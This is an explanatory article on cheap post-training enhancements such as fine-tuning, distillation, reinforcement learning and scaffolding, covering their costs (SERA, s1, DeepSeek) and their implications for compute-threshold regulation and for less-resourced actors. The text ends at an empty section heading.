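# Cheap capability enhancements and their spread to less-resourced actors

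## The argument from cheap enhancements

Cheap capability enhancements are techniques that make an artificial intelligence (AI) model more capable after its main training, at a small fraction of the cost of that training. Developers can train the model a little further on selected data, give it tools such as a web browser, add software that keeps it working through a long task, or let it compute for longer before it answers. The argument from cheap enhancements is that if a few thousand dollars buy a large improvement, small laboratories, open-source communities and criminals may be able to reach capabilities that only the richest companies could once afford. Laws that apply only to training runs above a certain size may then not cover these groups.

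### Turning a downloaded model into a coding agent

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights are set mainly during pretraining, the first and usually largest training run, in which an algorithm adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on an immense body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, such a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that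 its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can use the model only through a service.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of weights in active use and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes. Training a model with 13 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training it on another 1 billion tokens takes a thousandth of that, because T is a thousandth as large. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a model trained with a similar amount of compute, reports 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pretraining and 3.6 × 10²⁰ for the post-training stages, or about 0.7% as much. Post-training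 took a larger share of chip time, about 1.7% as much as pretraining (some 4,000 hours against 235,000), because it alternates between generating text, evaluating it and making small updates, which leaves the chips underused. FLOP counts therefore understate post-training's share of the cost.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that followed the typical steps of an enhancement. The researchers set out to make a coding agent, a program that repairs software with little human guidance. Their base model, meaning the existing model they enhanced, was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Its developer had already trained it beyond pretraining, so it could hold a conversation and call tools.

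On its own, such a model only returns text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory of what it has done and a procedure for working through a task. The team used SWE-agent, a published scaffold that lets a model view files, edit them, run commands and submit a finished change. The result of each action goes back to the model, which chooses the next one. The team measured performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public Python projects. A problem counts as solved if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks. Before the team's training, Qwen3-32B solved 24.4% of the problems.

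The team then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a much smaller set of data. The data were step-by-step records of a stronger open-weight model, GLM-4.6, making changes to 121 codebases. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The fine-tuned model's score rose to 49.5%. The project began with three researchers and 32 graphics processors. The researchers estimated that $2,000 was enough to beat earlier fully open-source results and $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model. Those sums cover generating the data and training on them, but not the pretraining of Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.6, which other organisations had paid for. The match with Devstral-Small-2 also holds only when each model is limited to a context of about 32,000 tokens. With a 64,000-token context, Devstral-Small-2 scored 59.1% and the Institute's model 54.2%.

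The Institute's model reached that second score without any change to its weights. The agent could read more and work longer, which is one way of using more test-time compute, the computing a model does while it answers. Other ways are to write out longer reasoning, or to make many attempts at the same problem and have a verifier (a program, model or person that judges answers) pick the best.

Where a program can check the answers, a follower can also train a model without a teacher. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open-weight model, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempted code repairs inside SWE-agent, hidden tests determined which attempts succeeded, and training made the successful behaviour more likely. One run used 10,240 attempts. Much of the work went into the tests.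 Of 2,001 audited tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct repairs, and models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two unseen benchmarks than models trained on the original ones. The audit relied on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so training without a teacher still depended on closed models from two of the leading developers.

### The survey that started it

The argument goes back to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023), a survey written when GPT-4 was new. The survey collected published results on "post-training enhancements" and sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

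Five points on one benchmark may mean more than ten on another, so the survey converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model of the same kind would need an estimated C′ FLOP of training to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C. In one experiment the survey used, a model with 6 billion weights proposed 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem and a trained verifier chose among them. The combination beat a model with 175 billion weights that answered without a verifier. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model used 26 times as much training compute as the smaller one, so they credited the verifier with a gain of more than 26.

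Most of the enhancements improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for their survey, and they acknowledged the resulting limitations. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well. Some comparisons involved models from different families, or models trained on too little data for their size. A large gain can also mean only that extra training compute does little to improve scores on that benchmark. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers had an estimated gain of 1,700 on one set of mathematics problems and 5 on another, and Davidson and colleagues called some of their estimates implausibly high. They trusted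 the general pattern more than any single number, which seems right.

The numbers also come from older models (GPT-3, PaLM and the first LLaMA models), many of which had none of the techniques until a researcher added one. Developers now build several of these techniques in before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. A model downloaded in 2026 probably already includes a given technique, so a multiplier measured on a bare 2022 model is a poor guide to what that technique would add.

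Davidson and colleagues' warning has held up better than their multipliers. Few organisations could pay for a frontier training run (the frontier being the most capable models publicly known at a given date), but many more people could afford to enhance a frontier model once it existed, perhaps in ways its developer had not foreseen. Davidson and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities using the best available enhancements, and developers to leave a safety margin for future ones. A regulator who watched only for large training runs would not notice the enhancements. The paper did not claim that actors with less compute would catch up with the leaders, and it noted that learning from a teacher model cannot improve the largest models, which have no better model to learn from.

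### Six premises and two conclusions

The step from "many people can improve a model" to "the gap closes" needs more than the survey supplied. Set out in full, the argument has these premises:

1. Enhancements are cheap compared with pretraining.
2. Followers, meaning actors with less compute than the frontier developers, can get a model, or the outputs of a model, good enough to build on.
3. New techniques reach followers quickly.
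4. The enhanced models come close to the frontier.
5. The leaders do not gain as much from the same techniques.
6. Malicious actors can do all of this too.

Advocates of this argument conclude that capability gaps close without frontier-scale compute, and that rules based on training compute fail to cover the resulting models.

The Allen Institute's project is good evidence that enhancement can be cheap and that a small team can find something to build on. It is much weaker evidence of how close such a team can get to the frontier, since it compared its model with other open-weight models on one benchmark. Even on that benchmark, the student model scored well below its teacher's 60.8%.

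*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the strongest claim about the gap, that the scale of pretraining "has been decoupled from frontier AI capability". This is an advocate's opinion. The paper's main example is GPT-5, which it says OpenAI trained with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and improved through post-training. The example supports the idea that post-training can be worth more than a larger pretraining run. But OpenAI is a leader, so the example also counts against the premise that leaders gain less from such techniques, and a leader can spend more on post-training than any small laboratory could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the weaker claim that distillation and decentralised training increasingly enable less well-resourced actors to develop and deploy powerful systems. It adds that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art.

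The conclusion about regulation depends instead on how training-compute thresholds work. A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law applies duties to a model or its developer. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and if models trainable below the threshold remain harmless. Cheap enhancements put the second condition in doubt, because someone other than the developer could make a harmless model dangerous while adding too few FLOP to trigger the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identified fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models as ways of staying under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the existing regimes and found none that attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model, though it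 still regards thresholds as a useful first screen. The researcher Sara Hooker goes further, calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Three kinds of follower

Actors with less compute than the frontier developers range from a company with thousands of chips to a student with one, and a premise that holds for the company may fail for the student. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, sort actors by how much they spend on training compute. For this argument, what each follower must borrow matters just as much.

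Well-funded trailing labs pretrain their own large models, so they do not depend on anyone else's weights. Examples are the Chinese company DeepSeek and the developer of GLM-4.6, a model with 357 billion weights. These labs also have the engineers to reproduce a new technique from a published description. Whether they close the gap with the leading labs depends mostly on what the leaders do with the same techniques.

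Small labs and open communities can fine-tune models but seldom pretrain any near the frontier. The Allen Institute team used a base model, a teacher and a scaffold that others had built. If nobody had published the weights of Qwen3-32B, a budget of $9,000 would have achieved very little. Published techniques may also be impractical for small teams. Shen and colleagues judged reinforcement learning difficult with one researcher, two engineers and two advisers, because it needs isolated environments for running code and a distributed system to coordinate the training.

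Individuals and small groups mostly use enhancements that others have finished. The Institute's agent, for example, runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which an individual can rent. They can benefit from an enhancement without the skill to produce it, but they get only the enhancements that someone else chose to make and release.

Malicious actors are defined by their intent and exist at every budget, from a lone offender to a state-backed group, so they are not a fourth kind of actor. Evidence that one of these can use a technique does not show that the other can.

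### A fixed level and a moving frontier

For a follower, "closing the gap" can mean reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the best model's score from last year, or catching up with the frontier, which has moved in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues make the same distinction in their model of falling training costs. An access effect lets more actors reach a given level of capability, while a performance effect raises the level that every actor, including the leaders, can achieve.

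If followers always trail the leaders by exactly twelve months, a figure chosen only for illustration, the capability lag (the time between a frontier model reaching a level and a follower's model reaching it) never shrinks. But followers will still have every capability the leaders have today in a year, including any that help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The distance to the frontier matters most to a company that sells access to the best model. For a government worried about a particular dangerous capability, whether followers reach that fixed level matters more, and the argument no longer needs the premise that leaders gain less from enhancements. Even if the leaders doubled their advantage, a training-compute threshold would still miss a small model that someone had made dangerous after its training.

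## What an enhancement costs to discover, adopt and run

The premise that enhancements are cheap compared with pretraining combines three costs. Researchers spend money discovering a technique, including on ideas that fail. Later adopters pay to apply it to a particular model. The enhanced model may then need more computing per answer than the original, and whoever runs it pays for the extra computing as long as they use it. The lowest prices in the literature are usually for adoption alone.

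### Costs in the 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute needed for most of the enhancements in their survey, both once for fine-tuning and each time the model answers. They measured fine-tuning compute as a share of the compute used in the original training, and compute per answer as a multiple of what the model needs without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | One-time cost (share of original training) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
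|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific data | about 10% | 1 |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | none | 10 |
| LATS, a software agent tested on programming problems | none | about 80 |
| Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold that searches through many partial solutions | none | 100 |
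| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | about 0.05% | 200 |

A small percentage of a model's training cost can still be a lot of money. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, more than most university groups could spend on one experiment, while 0.01% is $5,000.

Some of the savings in training were offset by the extra compute needed to run the model. In the verifier experiment described earlier, a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion. A model needs roughly 2 FLOP per active weight for every token it generates, so the larger model uses about 29 times as much compute as the smaller one for an answer of the same length. But the verifier multiplied the smaller model's compute by 200, so the two together used about seven times as much compute on each problem as the larger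 model.

An increase in the cost of each answer matters more the more often somebody uses the model. Davidson and colleagues point out that a single answer costs so little that a hundredfold increase hardly affects a person who wants to demonstrate a capability once. A company that answers millions of questions a day pays the increase on each one.

The survey left out human labour and did not estimate what the original researchers spent finding each technique. Its figures support the claim that adoption took little compute in 2023, but not the broader claim that enhancements are cheap.

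### Fine-tuning a reasoning model in 26 minutes

One of the best-known cheap enhancements came from a university-led team. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a closed model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Many groups tried to reproduce the result with tree search, teams of cooperating models and other methods. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would work.

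"s1: Simple test-time scaling" fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 difficult questions with written-out reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems across its two papers. The base model solved 8 problems and the fine-tuned model solved 15. The team then used a simple method to make the fine-tuned model reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop, the software suppressed the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. With this method it solved 17 problems. An early version of o1 had scored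 44.6%, equivalent to between 13 and 14 problems. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, however, the early o1 scored 73.3%, well ahead of the fine-tuned model's 59.6%.

The fine-tuning compute can be estimated from the chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it reached 40% of that, an assumed but ordinary rate, the run used:

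16 chips × 1,560 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

For pretraining, the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token applies. Alibaba, which developed the model, has given 18 trillion tokens as the size of the pretraining data for the Qwen2.5 series, so:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The fine-tuning used roughly 0.0003% as much compute as the pretraining. Both compute estimates are approximate, but the ratio would still be tiny if either were off by a factor of three.

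The $14 excludes the cost of nearly everything that made the result possible. Alibaba had paid for the base model, whose quality mattered. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of so few examples as a sign that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. Google had paid for the teacher model, Gemini. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version of the project replaced Gemini's reasoning with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which had its own development costs.

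The team also paid for far more data than it used. It collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer each one, generating about 59 worked solutions for every one it kept. After removing questions with errors or poor formatting, the team had two Qwen models attempt the rest and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the attempts, so that it could remove questions that were too easy. Choosing examples at random, or only for length or variety, reduced AIME performance by around 30% on average, while training on the whole collection brought no substantial gain. The team had to train and test several versions of the model to learn this. The figure also excludes the salaries of the ten authors.

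The $14 figure is still accurate as the cost of adoption. The team published its data and code, so somebody can repeat the fine-tuning without collecting and filtering data or working through failed versions. This costs a few dollars, as long as the base model remains free.

Running the model soon takes more compute than fine-tuning it did. In its best AIME result, the model wrote about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per problem, which takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About 21,000 such answers use as much compute as the fine-tuning did. A service that produced a million of them a day would use 47 times the fine-tuning compute daily.

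### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, extending the model's context length took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

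The cost DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run is plausible, though some observers doubted it, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of comparable or lower performance, had needed 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips. But V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which greatly reduces the computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula to estimate the chip-hours needed for a model with V3's size and training data. The result was about 2.5 million, close to the number DeepSeek reported.

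That check covers only the final run. DeepSeek said that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also depends on being able to rent about 2,000 advanced chips for two months, which US export controls make difficult for a Chinese company. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem is the bans on chip shipments.

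*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a much smaller sum for turning V3's pretrained-only base model into a reasoning model. The work took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price:

- $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model that the company trained only by reinforcement learning, without worked examples
- $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data
- $82,000 for training R1 itself.

Training raised R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. A developer that already had V3's weights could in principle have bought a similar improvement for a similar sum. A developer starting from nothing would also have needed the base model, and the two published costs add up to about $5.9 million. That total excludes the work of the people who checked some of the training examples. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion weights, which the company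 mentions without giving their cost.

The development costs of V3 and R1 also overlap, because R1 started from V3's base model and V3's post-training used reasoning produced by an R1-series model. DeepSeek lists only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, partly because the compute-intensive learning had already taken place when the R1-series model was trained.

### Reinforcement learning becomes a large expense

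When Davidson and colleagues wrote their survey, post-training mostly meant fine-tuning on a modest set of examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses far more compute because the model has to generate its own training material. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. Most of these attempts were useful for only one round of updates.

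DeepSeek's own reports show its post-training spending growing relative to pretraining over a single year. V3's post-training took about 0.2% as many chip-hours as its pretraining, and the work on R1 took 5.5% as many as V3's pretraining. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later model in the same family, the company put its post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It attributed part of the model's improvement to the larger budget and expected further spending to help. It also named insufficient spending on post-training as one of three reasons why open models were falling behind closed ones on difficult tasks. DeepSeek has an interest in presenting its own approach as the remedy, but its spending is evidence that post-training is not a negligible extra.

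If the 10% refers to the chip-hours of V3's pretraining, it amounts to at least 266,000 hours, or about $530,000 at $2 an hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a similar cost for another Chinese company, MiniMax, whose M1 model's reinforcement-learning stage took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or roughly $530,000. A well-funded company can afford these sums, but they are far beyond the budget of most students or volunteer projects. The cost also rises with the size of the pretraining run. If a leading developer spent an illustrative $300 million on pretraining, 10% would be $30 million.

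The chips are only part of the expense, because reinforcement learning also needs tasks with reliable automatic checks. DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 such tasks for V3.2. Its software searched millions of problem reports and fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an agent then built a working environment for each suitable case and confirmed that the known fix passed the tests. Another agent generated 1,827 artificial environments, such as a travel-planning service with its own database and tools. DeepSeek kept only the tasks from these artificial environments that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, so it also paid to generate and test tasks it discarded.

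*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a still more elaborate process. DeepSeek first fine-tuned separate specialist models for different subjects and improved each by reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. The largest version activates 49 billion weights for each token and processed 33 trillion tokens in pretraining. By the usual rule, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. If post-training used 10% as much compute as pretraining, as it did for V3.2, it would take nearly 10²⁴ FLOP. That is almost 30% of the compute used to pretrain V3, so an enhancement on this scale would require about as much compute as a substantial pretraining run two years earlier.

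Not every developer devotes this much chip time to it, and EngGPT2's share was less than 2%. The large shares come from developers trying to reach the frontier in reasoning and agent work. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

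### The price of finding out what works

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or had done the research there, give an unusually clear view of discovery costs. They studied which reinforcement learning methods keep improving a model as compute increases, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000 hours. Even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an older chip, 400,000 hours would cost $800,000, almost three times the published cost of R1.

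Most of their tests trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 other problems at regular intervals. They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, the model makes 90% of its possible gain by nine times C_mid and 99% by 99 times C_mid.

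Methods had different performance ceilings, and some that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. A small laboratory that compares two methods using little compute may therefore choose the wrong one. Some design choices also became unstable only after about 4,000 chip-hours, a point many academic projects would never reach. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community".

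Their results also show how little work it can take to adopt a discovery once somebody publishes it. MiniMax had traced one source of trouble to small numerical differences between the software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains it. Khatri and colleagues found that calculating the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other developers can now make that change in a few lines of code. The fitted curves also save money because they let a developer judge a method from the early part of a run. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

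A follower cannot copy a larger base model from the paper. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to include this study, notes that a much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-weight model while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer who has already paid for a large pretraining run gets more from each hour of later training.

Some enhancements are cheaper to discover. A new prompt or way of organising an agent requires no training, so one person can test it for the price of running a model. Inserting the word "Wait" is one example. The techniques that have become expensive to discover are those whose value shows only after a long training run.

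### Which enhancements are still cheap, and for whom

For individuals, the cheapest enhancements are those that don't change the model's weights. Prompts and published scaffolds cost nothing to adopt, and someone with a few important questions can tolerate a running cost 10 or even 100 times the original. Fine-tuning on a ready-made set of examples is also affordable, as the $14 run shows.

Small laboratories can also make their own data. The Allen Institute's coding agent cost $2,000 to $9,000, which is a realistic figure when a strong teacher model is available. Reinforcement learning is possible on a small scale too. Zhang and colleagues improved a small model on a specific type of task with a run of 10,240 attempts, about 520 times fewer than R1-Zero's run used. These examples are not evidence that a small laboratory could afford the training that produced R1 or V3.2.

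Anyone who applies a published recipe to a new base model has to repeat some of the tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the same institute, puts the cost of training its 32-billion-weight version at $2.75 million and the time for post-training at nine days. The team ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings, because theory offers little guidance on which settings will suit a given base model. Testing the intermediate versions took a larger share of the compute than during pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers.

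For well-funded trailing labs, however, a few hundred thousand dollars for reinforcement learning is a small addition to a pretraining run that costs millions. Enhancements are still cheap for them relative to pretraining, although less so each year as post-training takes a larger share of spending.

For less-resourced labs, the remaining difficulty may be the running cost. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of V3.2, called Speciale, with a weaker penalty on long answers. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, it reached a rating of 2701, close to the 2708 of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, but it used an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek kept the standard version's answers shorter to save money and time, and that version's rating was 2386. Token prices differ between models, and DeepSeek describes V3.2 as much cheaper than its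 closed rivals for agent work. But a lab short of chips can serve fewer users, or work on fewer problems at once, when each answer takes three and a half times as many tokens.

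## Why a strong base model is needed first

Every cheap enhancement described so far began with a model that someone else had paid to pretrain. How good that model has to be depends on what the enhancement does to it. If enhancement mainly draws out abilities the base model already has but uses unreliably, that model limits what a follower can achieve. If enhancement adds new abilities, a follower could start from a weak model and make up the difference afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have argued over which of these happens, mostly in connection with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique behind R1 and similar reasoning models.

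### One attempt or many

If a model's benchmark score rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it could already solve now and then. To tell these apart, researchers compare two measures. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is:

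pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) is 92%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the chance of success on a single attempt (pass@1) rises by 58 points, while pass@128 can rise by only about 8. In this case, training has made the model more likely to produce a solution it could already find. If the model had never solved the problem in 128 attempts before training and solves it regularly afterward, training seems to have added a new capability.

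That second inference is less certain. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so a model that fails all 128 attempts may still be able to solve the problem occasionally. More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

### The original model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied pass@k to models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, using tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, along with a Llama model from Meta. The trained models beat the originals on a single attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the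 tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

The team's own training run showed a similar trade-off. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

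Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The original model had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The check covered only about six competition mathematics problems per model, too few to settle much. The original models also caught up on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

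Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a mathematical reason for this dependence on the base model. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and each attempt receives a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt:

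advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A stronger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more of the training problems, so it can learn from more of them.

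DeepSeek ran into this limit when it tried the reinforcement learning that had turned V3's base model into R1-Zero on a 32-billion-weight model. It did not work well, but distillation did. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attributes the poor result to the smaller model's worse starting point and recommends teaching such a model sound reasoning before rewarding it. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised a model's results above those of its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

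Later studies have mostly found the same pattern in ordinary training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model failed by default but solved after training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. Short training mainly improved answer formatting, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

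In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to the models they had started from, all of which could already reason at length. When Yang set a low limit on answer length, most of the change in score came from whether a model finished in time. With enough room, most of it came from being right more often on problems the starting model could also solve. Problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets, after Yang subtracted the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only five (3.5%) held up under further sampling and reading.

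### The same training on different models

Base models of equal size can respond very differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion weights, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, the player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

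Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. The team then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. With the same reinforcement learning, Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

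A follower can therefore repair some weaknesses in a base model cheaply. The follower has to know what is missing, however, and usually needs a stronger model to write the examples. Gandhi and colleagues warned that preparing a model on a single game may not help it on other tasks, but they got a similar improvement by training Llama further on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits. *Select and Improve* (2026) also found that earlier training limits what reinforcement learning can develop. A model previously trained on only one of two strategies improved on the type of problem that suited that strategy and hardly at all on the other type, while a model trained on both learned when to use each.

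*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, by giving each attempt a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not the answer was right. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The same uninformative rewards usually did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

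Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplified a behavior from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as computer code, even when it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers that used code above 90%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if every answer had used code and the accuracy of such answers had stayed the same, the score would have reached only 61%, about ten points below the score after random rewards.

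Researchers still disagree about why faulty rewards can improve a model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to a step in GRPO that limits the size of each update, which can favour whatever the model already tends to do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, calls the question open and lists two rival explanations: that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining, and that strong models of any family can benefit. The effect also appears in models other than Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and other faulty rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the mathematics score of one version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although the training prompts contained only a general instruction and a string of random tokens.

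In all of these explanations, the result depends on what the model had already learned. A follower who reads about a large, cheap gain on a Qwen model therefore can't assume the same recipe will work on another base model. The gain may not even show that the reward taught the model anything.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

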